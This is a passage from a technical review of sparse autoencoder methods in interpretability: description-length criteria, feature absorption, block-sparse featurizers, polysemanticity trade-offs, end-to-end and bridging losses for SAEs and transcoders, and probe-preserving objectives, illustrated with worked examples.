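$$\mathrm{DL} \le L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where log₂ D bits name an active feature and B bits give its strength. A larger dictionary usually allows a lower L0 at the same error, so one factor falls while the other rises, and the shortest description tends to lie somewhere in between.

A sender who knows how often each strength occurs can do better by giving common values short codewords. The average cost per feature is then its entropy. For a feature that is simply on or off, and on with probability p, the entropy is

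$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A feature that is on half the time takes 1 bit per input to encode, and one that is on 1% of the time takes about 0.08 bits.

Compression alone would be a poor guide to meaning, since a zip file is short and nobody can read it. A powerful nonlinear autoencoder could also shorten the codes, but the effect of one strength might then depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a code z, then

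$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Additivity means that someone who understands each feature separately also understands any combination of them. Researchers rely on this when they label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly and ignore the other features active there. A linear decoder guarantees additivity for the activations because it sums the features' contributions, but for explanations in words additivity is only an assumption. It fails for a "fake" feature and a "passport" feature, because a fake passport is not a passport in the way that a red passport is.

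Independent additivity also requires the length of a code to be the sum of the lengths for its separate features, even when a joint code would be shorter.

### Checking the GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with an SAE Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They compare the SAE with sending the 768 numbers directly, and with a "one-hot" dictionary that has an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so exactly one feature is active for any text.

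| Code for one activation | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 features | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| The 768 numbers themselves | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One-hot dictionary, as published | 7 × 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 13,993 |
| One-hot dictionary, by the bound | 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 2,006 |

The published one-hot figure is wrong. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying one text among all possible texts takes about 1,999 bits. The bound adds 7 bits for the strength, but the published figure multiplies by 7 instead. When a reader of the post could only reproduce 1,999, Ayonrinde confirmed the multiplication and replied that 1,999 is still more than 1,405.

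That is true, but the SAE's advantage over the one-hot dictionary falls from a factor of ten to 1.4. The order of the two extremes also reverses, and the one-hot dictionary now gives a far shorter description than the raw numbers.

The comparison with the raw numbers has a different problem, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while they treat the other two codes as exact. A standard formula from information theory shows how much this matters. To send a number with variance σ² and an average squared error of δ, an ideal code needs at most

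$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta} \ \text{ bits}$$

With δ at 7% of the variance, this is 1.92 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits for all 768. Unequal variances and correlations between the numbers would reduce the total further. The SAE's description can also be shortened, to about 1,100 bits, because the bound includes unnecessary bits for the order in which the sender lists the active features. These rough figures don't settle whether the SAE gives the shorter description when both codes are allowed the same error. The example does show that a moderately sparse SAE can give a shorter description than a maximally sparse dictionary, which we could not learn by comparing their L0.

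### When a combined feature saves bits

Description length and sparsity can rank dictionaries differently, even when the dictionaries have only two or three features. Suppose the spam filter's activations record whether a message asks for payment (A) and whether it mentions a deadline (B). Each property is present in 10% of messages. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both fire when a message has both properties. Another has three features that never fire together, one each for A alone, B alone, and both. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

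| | L0 with 1% overlap | Bits with 1% overlap | L0 with 8% overlap | Bits with 8% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Three features | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The two-feature dictionary has a description length of 2H(0.1) regardless of overlap. With a 1% overlap, which is what chance would produce, the three-feature dictionary's description length is 2H(0.09) + H(0.01), which is slightly longer. At most one of its features can be on, but independent additivity requires the sender to encode all three separately. With an 8% overlap, its description length is 2H(0.02) + H(0.08), which is much shorter than that of the two-feature dictionary. Minimising L0 would select the three-feature dictionary in both cases.

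Ayonrinde and colleagues give a rule of thumb that two features typically give a shorter description when the correlation between A and B is smaller than the probability of A. In this example the crossover comes at an overlap of about 2.5%, or a correlation of 0.16, so the rule is roughly right. They distinguish useful feature splitting, such as a broad feature for mathematical terminology being replaced by separate ones for quantifiers and category theory, from wasteful splitting, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Description length gives a reason to reject some wasteful splitting.

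Choosing the shortest description doesn't protect general features when concepts are closely related, though. With an 8% overlap, the feature for "asks for payment" in the shorter dictionary fires on only 2% of messages, although 10% ask for payment. Absorption is a worse problem. Suppose that 10% of messages ask for payment and a fifth of those are invoices. Separate features for requests and invoices take H(0.1) + H(0.02), or 0.610 bits. The absorbed dictionary, in which the request feature stays off for invoices, takes H(0.08) + H(0.02), or 0.544 bits. Counting bits feature by feature therefore leads to the same wrong choice as counting active features.

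Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the decoder. They arrange features in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, as with "bird" under "animal". The sender says whether a message asks for payment, and mentions invoices only if it does:

$$H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B \mid A}) = H(0.1) + 0.1\,H(0.2) = 0.541 \ \text{bits}$$

The tree always gives a shorter description than the absorbed dictionary because it uses the fact that the two absorbed features never occur together. It also satisfies a looser form of independent additivity, since a person can understand each tree without knowing about the others. But the tree's description is less than 0.003 bits shorter here, and a slightly imperfect encoder could cancel that difference. Choosing by L0 would rule out the tree, because its L0 is 0.12 and the absorbed dictionary's is 0.10.

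Ayonrinde and colleagues didn't train a tree-structured SAE. Building a hierarchy into the architecture wouldn't guarantee a sensible hierarchy, as Grandien and colleagues found with images.

### Description length as a tie-breaker

Two codes for the same activation can have the same L0 and the same error. For example, the activation (2, 1) can be written as 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or as (1, 0) + (1, 1). *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* (2024), a follow-up to the MDL-SAE proposal, points out that such codes can lead to very different explanations and suggests choosing the one with the shorter description.

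The choice depends on which strengths are common. If the feature (1, 0) has a strength of 1 half the times it fires and a strength of 2 one time in sixteen, then encoding a strength of 1 takes 1 bit and encoding a strength of 2 takes 4. Unless the other features offset this difference, the code with two strengths of 1 is shorter. But the argument is partly circular, because the frequencies come from codes that some encoder has already chosen. If an encoder always used the other code, a strength of 2 would be common and would take fewer bits. The tie-breaker therefore favors using one code consistently, but it may not determine which one if the encoder doesn't already use either more often.

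The post also gives an example from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for the language model Gemma 2. Three features in one of these SAEs approximately satisfy f₃ = f₂ − 0.01f₁, so f₁ and f₂ can describe the same activation as f₁ and f₃. The automatic descriptions for one pair concern only symbols, while the other pair includes a feature for expressing inability. But because the coefficient is only 0.01, f₂ and f₃ point in almost the same direction, so the difference between their labels may come more from the labelling method than from the codes.

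### Line segments in handwritten digits

In their experiments, Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length only to choose between trained SAEs. They fix a tolerance, train SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size and L0, and keep those within the tolerance. For each remaining SAE, they round the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, compute the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths, and add up these entropies. They select the SAE with the smallest total.

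They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with BatchTopK SAEs that all reached a squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each nonzero strength to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001. The features depended strongly on the dictionary size.

- With a small dictionary and a high L0, features were short fragments that could belong to many digits, or dense patterns spread across the image. Most of the bits went on strengths.
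- With a very large dictionary and a low L0, features looked like whole digits, close to copies of training images. Most of the bits went on saying which features were active.
- The shortest description lay between these, with features that resembled longer pen strokes and could appear in several digits.

Pen strokes are a sensible answer, and sparsity alone would have led towards the near-copies. Ayonrinde and colleagues connect the result with synthetic experiments by Bricken and colleagues, in which entropy dipped similarly at the correct number of features. The MNIST evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one small set of images rather than a language model's activations, and the judgement that strokes are the most meaningful features is based on visual inspection. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a range of SAEs to select one. Adding an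 entropy term to the loss would avoid that, but Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Choices that change the winner

Before using description length to rank SAEs, a researcher has to choose the numerical precision, the tolerance and how many bits to count for the dictionary. Two hypothetical SAEs for GPT-2 small with the same reconstruction error illustrate how much these choices matter. The narrow one has 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, and the wide one has 1.6 million features and an L0 of 50.

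| Bits per activation | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 7-bit strengths, dictionary free | 1,405 | 1,380 |
| 2-bit strengths, dictionary free | 1,080 | 1,130 |
| 7-bit strengths, dictionary spread over 100 million activations | 1,406 | 1,466 |

When strengths are recorded precisely, each active feature takes many bits, so having fewer of them shortens the description. When strengths are coarse, most of the bits go to identifying which feature is active, and the narrow SAE gives the shorter description. Including the bits needed for the dictionary (768 seven-bit numbers for each feature) also reverses the order if there are 100 million activations, but not if there are a billion.

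Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the precision by experiment, rounding feature values more coarsely until the error becomes too large. A reader suggested giving each feature its own precision, since the network may use some features only as on-off switches. Ayonrinde and colleagues used one precision for all features, although the entropy calculation already assigns fewer bits to a feature with few distinct values.

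Leaving the dictionary out of the description length is riskier. Suppose someone stores a billion activations and uses each one as a feature. Naming an entry takes 30 bits, far fewer than any SAE in the table needs. If the dictionary's bits aren't counted, this is the shortest description of that data set, but it explains nothing. Counting them adds 5,376 bits for each activation. Requiring accurate reconstruction on new text would also rule out the stored list, and Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend measuring the error on test data when the data set is small. They concede that the method can't always exclude such solutions, because the outcome depends on the tolerance and the data.

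The tolerance can determine whether the features mix concepts. In the example where payment requests and deadlines overlap on 8% of messages, a single feature could fire on any message with either property and always reconstruct both. Its description takes H(0.12), or 0.529 bits, compared with 0.685 bits for the best exact dictionary above, and its average squared error is 0.04. Under this rule, anyone who accepts an error of 0.04 should merge the two concepts.

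One SAE can also give the shorter description when a large error is allowed, and another when the error must be small. Ayonrinde expected this to happen with a fixed precision but hadn't tested it carefully. If it does, the best SAE for a network depends on how much error is allowed.

Measurements based on an SAE's entropy have some of the same dependence. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a network holds by computing each SAE feature's share of the total strength and taking the exponential of the entropy of those shares (with natural logarithms). Five features with equal shares count as five, while one dominant feature and a few rare ones count as little more than one. In toy models the estimate correlated well with the true count (r = 0.94). But with the 8% overlap and all strengths equal to 1, it gives 2 for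 the two-feature dictionary and about 2.4 for the three-feature one, although both describe the same activations exactly.

### Blocks of directions

Description length can also help decide what kind of object a feature should be. When a concept forms a circle, as the days of the week seem to, an SAE needs several single-direction features to cover different parts of the circle.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, give each concept a block of b directions instead. Their block-sparse featurizers reconstruct an activation as

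$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where S is the set of active blocks, D_g holds the b directions of block g, and z_g holds b strengths, which can be positive or negative. In two of their three versions, only the k blocks with the largest overall strength stay active. The "vanilla" version learns its encoder and decoder separately, while the "Grassmannian" version uses the same directions for both and keeps those within a block at right angles. A third version, the group lasso, has a penalty that shrinks whole blocks towards zero. With b = 1, a block is a single direction, as in an SAE.

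A person can read each block on its own, but has to read the coordinates inside a block together. Ayonrinde and colleagues had already said that such groups are compatible with independent additivity.

The count of bits here is more complete than the one for MDL-SAEs:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The terms are the bits needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active, their strengths, the residual r that the blocks fail to reconstruct, and the dictionary, whose bits are shared among N activations. The formula ½ log₂(σ²/δ) gives the bits for the strengths and the residual, so the tolerance δ also fixes the precision. Including the residual counts the bits each featurizer needs to reach the same error, which removes the unfairness in the GPT-2 comparison.

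Blocks save bits mainly because one label covers several directions. With 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks active, naming the active blocks takes about 164 bits. An SAE with the same 24,576 directions, 48 of them active, needs about 497 bits. Larger blocks leave less residual but require more strengths, so beyond some size, enlarging them no longer shortens the description.

To choose the tolerance, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image network from Meta, and measured how well a simple classifier trained on them still performed. Performance on classification and segmentation barely dropped until variance explained fell below about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9 to retain 95% of its accuracy. This method bases the tolerance on tasks people use the network for, but an auditor interested in depth would therefore accept a different set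 of features from one interested in object classes.

Across 96 configurations of the Grassmannian version, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four directions, typically about three, at a tolerance of 20% of the variance. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes best. The group lasso worked with the largest blocks, but many of their dimensions were nearly unused. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and the grid of sizes is coarse, and they trust the general advantage of moderate blocks more than any exact size. A separate measurement also supports moderate blocks, since even blocks with 16 directions available used about three of them on average.

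Shorter descriptions coincided with some signs that the features were meaningful. In the image classifier InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covered all orientations and represented them as a continuous loop. On DINOv3, the best single block for an ImageNet class detected that class better than the best SAE feature at every sparsity level tested.

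On artificial data with known shapes such as circles and spheres, the best-matching block reconstructed 93 to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE feature. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because no single direction can reconstruct a sphere. The curve result is more persuasive, since researchers had studied those neurons for years without finding the loop as one unit. The tests on real networks all use image models, so they don't establish that three is a typical size for concepts in language.

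### Why short codes can mix concepts

The dictionary with a combined feature for payment requests and deadlines had both the lower L0 and the shorter description when the overlap was large. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this conflict in general. A polysemantic feature responds to several concepts. If the true concept directions v₁, …, vₙ are known, they measure the polysemanticity of a dictionary with m features as

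$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

A feature that points along a true concept contributes 0 to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. The three-feature dictionary for payments and deadlines therefore has a P of about 0.17, and the two-feature dictionary has a P of 0.

The other two quantities are the rate, which here means L0 rather than a count of bits, and the distortion, which is the squared error. Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the smallest achievable rate at a given distortion, or the smallest distortion at a given rate. This holds for any set of SAEs, because a stricter limit can only remove candidates. The result is weak for the same reason, and single-meaning features might not require a higher rate or distortion at all.

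Showing when the cost is positive requires stronger assumptions, namely that concepts are perpendicular, there are no offsets, and features are plain sums of true concepts. Suppose a third concept, C, is a Portuguese greeting that appears in 10% of messages and never together with a payment request or a deadline. The SAE has room for only two features. If each feature has a single meaning, the dictionary must leave out one concept, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. The dictionary could instead use one feature for A and B together and another for C, which makes an error only when A or B occurs without the other. That error is 0.04 with an 8% overlap and 0.18 with a 1% overlap.

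In this setting, replacing the B feature with a joint feature for A and B, while keeping C, reduces the error exactly when B occurs more often with A than without it. Mencattini and colleagues stress that the benefit of mixing concepts depends on how often they occur together, for which correlation is at best a proxy. They give a case where mixing is optimal even though the concepts are uncorrelated, which can happen when both are so common that they often coincide by chance.

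Their simulations agree with this account. In one, a small SAE started with features close to the true concepts, and training rotated them into mixtures as the error fell. In another, they placed 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, too few for all the concepts to be perpendicular, and added a penalty on mixed features. Stricter limits on mixing still required a higher L0 or a larger error. So the effect doesn't depend on the calculation's assumption that the concepts are perpendicular, and better optimisation wouldn't remove it.

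A short and accurate code should therefore have single-meaning features only when the concepts rarely occur together, or when the SAE has enough features and a high enough L0 that mixing concepts gains little. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without a trade-off requires different training data, not a different architecture. Other options accept a trade-off. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, give up some reconstruction to protect general features. The measure P also depends on the list of true concepts. If "payment request with a deadline" is on that list, the combined feature is perfectly pure, but the activations can't be used to determine whether it belongs there.

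No such list exists for a language model, so researchers rely on substitute measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of these on existing SAEs for Gemma. They reasoned that a valid measure should show less mixing in SAEs with a higher L0 and a larger error. For TopK SAEs, scores from automatic descriptions contradicted this expectation in 89% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The best measure, which tests how well a few features detect a labelled concept, still contradicted it in 35%.

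These percentages are weaker evidence against the measures than they look. The theorem concerns the least mixed SAE possible within a given budget, but the comparisons use SAEs that weren't trained to avoid mixing. An SAE with a higher L0 and a larger error than another could mix concepts less, but nothing in its training makes it do so. If it mixes them more, an accurate measure will show more mixing, and this will be counted as a change in the wrong direction.

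## Training features to reproduce the model's output

Sparsity penalties, Matryoshka losses and bit counts change how an SAE divides up an activation, but the SAE is usually still trained to rebuild the activation with a small squared error. This rewards a feature for how far it moves the activation, whether or not later layers respond.

### What squared error rewards

Suppose an activation in the hypothetical spam filter consists of two numbers, c for capitals and p for payment. The value of c is 2 for messages in capitals and −2 for others, and the later layers ignore it. The value of p is 0.5 for messages that ask for payment and −0.5 for others, and the later layers multiply it by 4 to get the log-odds of spam. The filter therefore gives a spam probability of 0.88 to messages that ask for payment and 0.12 to others. If each property occurs in half of all messages, independently of the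 other, an SAE with room for one feature has these options.

| Feature kept | Squared error | KL divergence of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Payment | 4 | 0 |

Squared error strongly favours the capitals feature, although a filter that runs on it would give every message a 50% chance of being spam.

Braun and colleagues found a similar case in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The activations there vary most along one direction, on which the first token of every text has an extreme value. At other positions, replacing the value with one from a different text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions. Yet their ordinary SAE tracked this direction closely and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from it. These features capture real variation in the activations, but they take up space in the dictionary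 to record a difference that has little effect on the output.

### Three losses

Braun and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE with the same encoder and decoder but different losses. The ordinary kind, which they call local, has the usual squared error and L1 penalty at its own layer l:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)} - \hat{a}^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here a is the original activation, â is the SAE's output, z is the list of feature strengths and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty.

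To train an end-to-end SAE, they put â in place of a, run the rest of the network on it, and compare the resulting next-token distribution ŷ with the original distribution y:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The error signal passes back through the later layers to the SAE, but the weights of those layers stay frozen. Otherwise the network could adapt to the SAE, and the features would describe a different network from the one under study. This loss does not require the SAE's output to resemble the activation it replaces.

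The last kind also has to match the activations at later layers, which Braun and colleagues call downstream reconstruction:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

L is the number of layers, and β_l sets the weight of the downstream errors. The sum leaves out layer l itself so that the SAE has some freedom to drop what the network doesn't need.

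### Fewer features for the same loss

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs from layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the cross-entropy loss by similar amounts. A feature counts as live if it fired at least once on 500,000 tokens.

| SAE | L0 | Live features | CE loss increase | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
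| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The end-to-end SAE needed 40% as many active features per token (L0) as the local one. In layer 10, L0 was 163 for the local SAE, 62 for the end-to-end SAE, and 70 for the end-to-end SAE with the downstream term. Braun and colleagues found that enlarging the local SAE's dictionary by two-thirds or doubling its training data made no noticeable difference. The reduction in live features is less certain, because raising the learning rate also lowers their number in all three kinds of SAE.

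These savings are also large when measured in bits. If each feature strength takes 7 bits and the dictionary contains only live features, the bound used for MDL-SAEs gives about 1,500 bits per token for the local SAE, 770 for the SAE with the downstream term, and 590 for the pure end-to-end SAE. Setting a tolerance on CE loss and then picking the shortest description would therefore select the pure end-to-end SAE.

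CE loss is very close to what the end-to-end SAEs train on, so this comparison favours them. Braun and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good answer if the SAE gets its performance in the same way as the network does.

End-to-end training was 2 to 3.5 times slower across the layers tested, because every step runs the rest of the network. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) tests a faster schedule on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. It trains on squared error for the first 95% of 500 million tokens, then adds the KL term for the last 25 million and rescales the two terms to balance them. If the slowdown were the same as for GPT-2, the whole run would take 5 to 13% longer than local training.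 According to *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026), this short finetune recovers much of the benefit of end-to-end training. It also keeps the squared-error term at the SAE's own layer, which pure end-to-end training drops.

### The same output by a different route

Suppose the spam filter's later layers compute the log-odds of spam as 2u₁ + 2u₂, where u₁ is evidence of a payment request and u₂ is evidence of a deadline. A message with both has the activation (1, 1) and log-odds of 4. An SAE that outputs (2, 0) for this message also produces log-odds of 4, and so does one that outputs (0, 2). All three outputs give a KL divergence of zero, so the end-to-end loss does not favor the correct one. Someone who read the features of the SAE that outputs (2, 0) would conclude that the filter flagged the message only because it asked for payment.

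Braun and colleagues' pure end-to-end SAE seems to have used this kind of freedom. Its outputs matched the original model's about as well as the local SAE's did, but its activations at every later layer were much further from the originals. Some of the difference is scale. In layer 6, excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAE's output had on average 31% of the length of the activation it replaced, compared with 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each use, so it can still work with a shorter vector, but whatever later layers add is then about three times as large relative to that vector. Correcting for scale improved the match considerably, but the end-to-end SAE's activations were still further from the originals than the local SAE's.

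L0 and CE loss were stable across random seeds for all three kinds of SAE. Two local runs learned similar dictionaries, as did two runs with the downstream term, but two pure end-to-end runs learned quite different ones. We would expect this from the filter example, since such a run can settle on (2, 0), (0, 2) or anything in between.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found the same pattern in transcoders for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For each feature in one run, they identified the most similar feature in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

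| Transcoder | Trained on squared error | Trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Local training looks stable here partly because the measure is lenient. Several features in one run can all match the same feature in the other, so a high average doesn't mean the dictionaries correspond one to one. Paulo and Belrose required one-to-one matches and found that even locally trained SAEs shared only a minority of their features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report similarly low overlap between SAEs trained on different amounts of data. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens preserved the network's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its features had a strict match in the larger run. With 5 million tokens, the figure was 2%. So the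 2024 finding that local SAEs are robust to the seed is best read as meaning that they are more robust than end-to-end SAEs.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two such runs will learn the same features if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique up to reordering. In the filter example, the end-to-end loss has several best solutions that differ by more than order, so more data wouldn't make the runs' features match.

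### What the downstream term repairs and what it gives back

The downstream term penalizes confusing (2, 0) with (1, 1) if the next layer keeps payment requests and deadlines separate, because the confusion changes that layer's activations. If the next layer immediately adds the two together, the term is the same either way. The mistake then has no effect on later layers, but the SAE's features still misrepresent what its own layer contained.

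In GPT-2 the repair worked well by Braun and colleagues' measures. In the later layers, the SAE with the downstream term had a reconstruction error extremely close to that of the local SAE, and its features were about as stable across seeds as the local SAE's. It also tracked the unimportant direction in layer 10 only weakly. Outside the first position, the original and reconstructed values along that direction had a correlation of 0.26, and 2 of its features fell in the cluster where the local SAE had 593.

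The downstream SAE preserved the model's output nearly as well as the pure end-to-end SAE, at similar sparsity. Among the SAEs that Braun and colleagues matched on L0 in layer 6, the pure end-to-end SAE raised the CE loss by 0.099 with an L0 of 39.7, and the downstream SAE raised it by 0.124 with an L0 of 36.8. The local SAE raised it by 0.228 with an L0 of 42.8.

Adding the downstream term removes more of the gain in the geometry of the dictionary. As a rough sign of feature splitting, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. The average was 0.166 lower in the pure end-to-end SAE than in the local one, but only 0.04 lower with the downstream term. The features still differed somewhat. The local SAE had separate features for "led by", "killed by", "Posted by" and several other phrases, while features of the downstream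 version fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

The downstream term also brings back squared error, which favors large directions. Braun and colleagues concede that this may encourage functionally less important features. In GPT-2, each layer adds its result to a running vector, so anything the SAE drops at layer 6 will usually still be missing at layer 7, where the loss penalizes the omission. The size of this effect depends on the term's weight, β, which they set to 2.5 in layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 in layer 10. They describe the weights as difficult to tune and say they did little to refine this loss, so a better version may exist.

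### Replacing every layer at once

An SAE at a single layer can exploit only the layers after it. When transcoders replace several layers, they can also exploit each other.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders end to end to replace all four MLPs of their small model, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it (modified inputs). Alternatively, a single transcoder can replace one MLP while the rest of the model stays unchanged. A transcoder that computed exactly what its MLP computes would do equally well in all these settings. The table shows the CE loss increase of the per-layer transcoders in the setting they were trained in and in one other setting.

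| Training setting | Same setting | Different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Modified inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean inputs) |
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (modified inputs) |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four inserted) |

The original model has a loss of 2.71, so an increase of 2.9 more than doubles it. This means the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 18 on geometric average. Cross-layer transcoders failed in the same way.

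Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failures to transcoders compensating for each other's errors. If an early transcoder always outputs 80% of what its MLP would, a later one can learn to multiply its input by 1.25. The final output is then right, which is what the transcoders were trained for, even though neither describes its MLP correctly. When the later transcoder receives a clean input, it still multiplies by 1.25, so its output is too large.

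Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure that disagreement between seeds is a serious fault, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That is possible in general, but it's a poor defence of these transcoders because their accuracy depends so heavily on where their inputs come from.

The comparison helps promote the method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduce, which decomposes weights and trains on many random and adversarial ablations. The method's CE loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three settings. However, the best transcoders beat it in their own setting, and their failures in the other settings are too large to explain by poor tuning.

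### Bridging losses

If a transcoder fails on inputs it wasn't trained on, one remedy is to train it on a mixture of inputs. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) do this with a "bridging loss" in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They study what changed when DeepSeek turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, into a reasoning model that works through problems at length. In each of the 28 layers, they keep the base model's MLP and add a sparse transcoder, or adapter, trained to supply the difference between this MLP's output and that of the reasoning model's MLP. The attention layers come from the reasoning model.

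The loss includes the KL divergence of the final output, the squared error at every layer and a sparsity penalty, much like Braun and colleagues' loss with the downstream term. The bridging terms then switch between the two models partway through:

$$\sum_{\ell} \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\, M^{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\, \hat{M}^{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)$$

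In the left-hand sum, the version with adapters runs up to layer ℓ and produces ĥ, and the real reasoning model M finishes from there. In the right-hand sum, the real model starts and the version with adapters finishes. In both cases, the output should match the reasoning model's output y. With 28 layers, there are about 268 million ways to mix real and replaced layers, and the bridging terms cover only the 54 mixtures that switch once between the two. To save compute, Hu and colleagues pick one layer at random for the switch at each training step.

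Their test without the bridging loss is the most informative part, because the remaining loss has the same components as the one in Braun and colleagues' downstream version. The squared error at each layer stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose substantially when they replaced only some of the layers with adapters. It rose most when the original layers came first and the adapters came last, so that the adapters received clean inputs. A low squared error at later layers is therefore weaker evidence of the same computation than it appears in the GPT-2 results, because a small error can still lie in a direction to which the remaining layers are very sensitive.

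With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always did less damage than replacing all of them. Most of these tests repeat situations from training, but Hu and colleagues also replaced a single layer in the middle of the model, which requires two switches, and this too did less damage than replacing every layer.

Experiments that removed or suppressed features give better evidence than matching outputs that some of the features affect the model's behavior. About 5,600 features (2.4%) were involved in producing words of hesitation such as "wait". Removing them from the adapters more than halved the length of responses without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy.

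With the adapters, the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 13.6% of the time at an L0 of 0.1 and 9.2% at an L0 of 10, compared with 28.5% without them. The adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. But small errors build up over thousands of tokens, and at an L0 of 1.4 about 8% of responses broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model. An adapter's task is also easier than an ordinary transcoder's because it models only the difference between two MLPs, so it is unclear whether a bridging loss would work as well for transcoders that replace whole MLPs.

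### What a classifier can still read

End-to-end training preserves the information that the network uses to predict the next token. Researchers often want other information, such as whether a text is in French, and they train a linear classifier, called a probe, to read it from the activations. Deshpande asks which of this information a probe can still read when it is retrained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations.

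Let X hold the activations for n examples, one per row, and let y hold the values that the probe should predict. A ridge probe, which pays a penalty λ for large weights, makes the predictions

$$G\,(G + n\lambda I)^{-1}\,y, \qquad G = XX^\top$$

where G holds the dot product of every pair of activations. The distortion of the readout is the squared distance between these predictions and those of a new probe trained on the reconstruction.

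Two reconstructions with the same squared error and L0 can distort different readouts. Suppose two messages have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the coordinates represent payment requests and deadlines, and λ is 0.5. One SAE returns (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. The first SAE lowers the probe's prediction for the payment request from 0.5 to 0.2 and leaves the deadline prediction unchanged. The second lowers the deadline prediction by the same amount and leaves the payment request prediction unchanged.

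Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE adds the average distortion over random targets to the squared error, so it needs no labels. This changes how much size matters. If an SAE could keep only a fixed number of directions, squared error would charge it σ² for dropping one with total squared strength σ², whereas the distortion term charges

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

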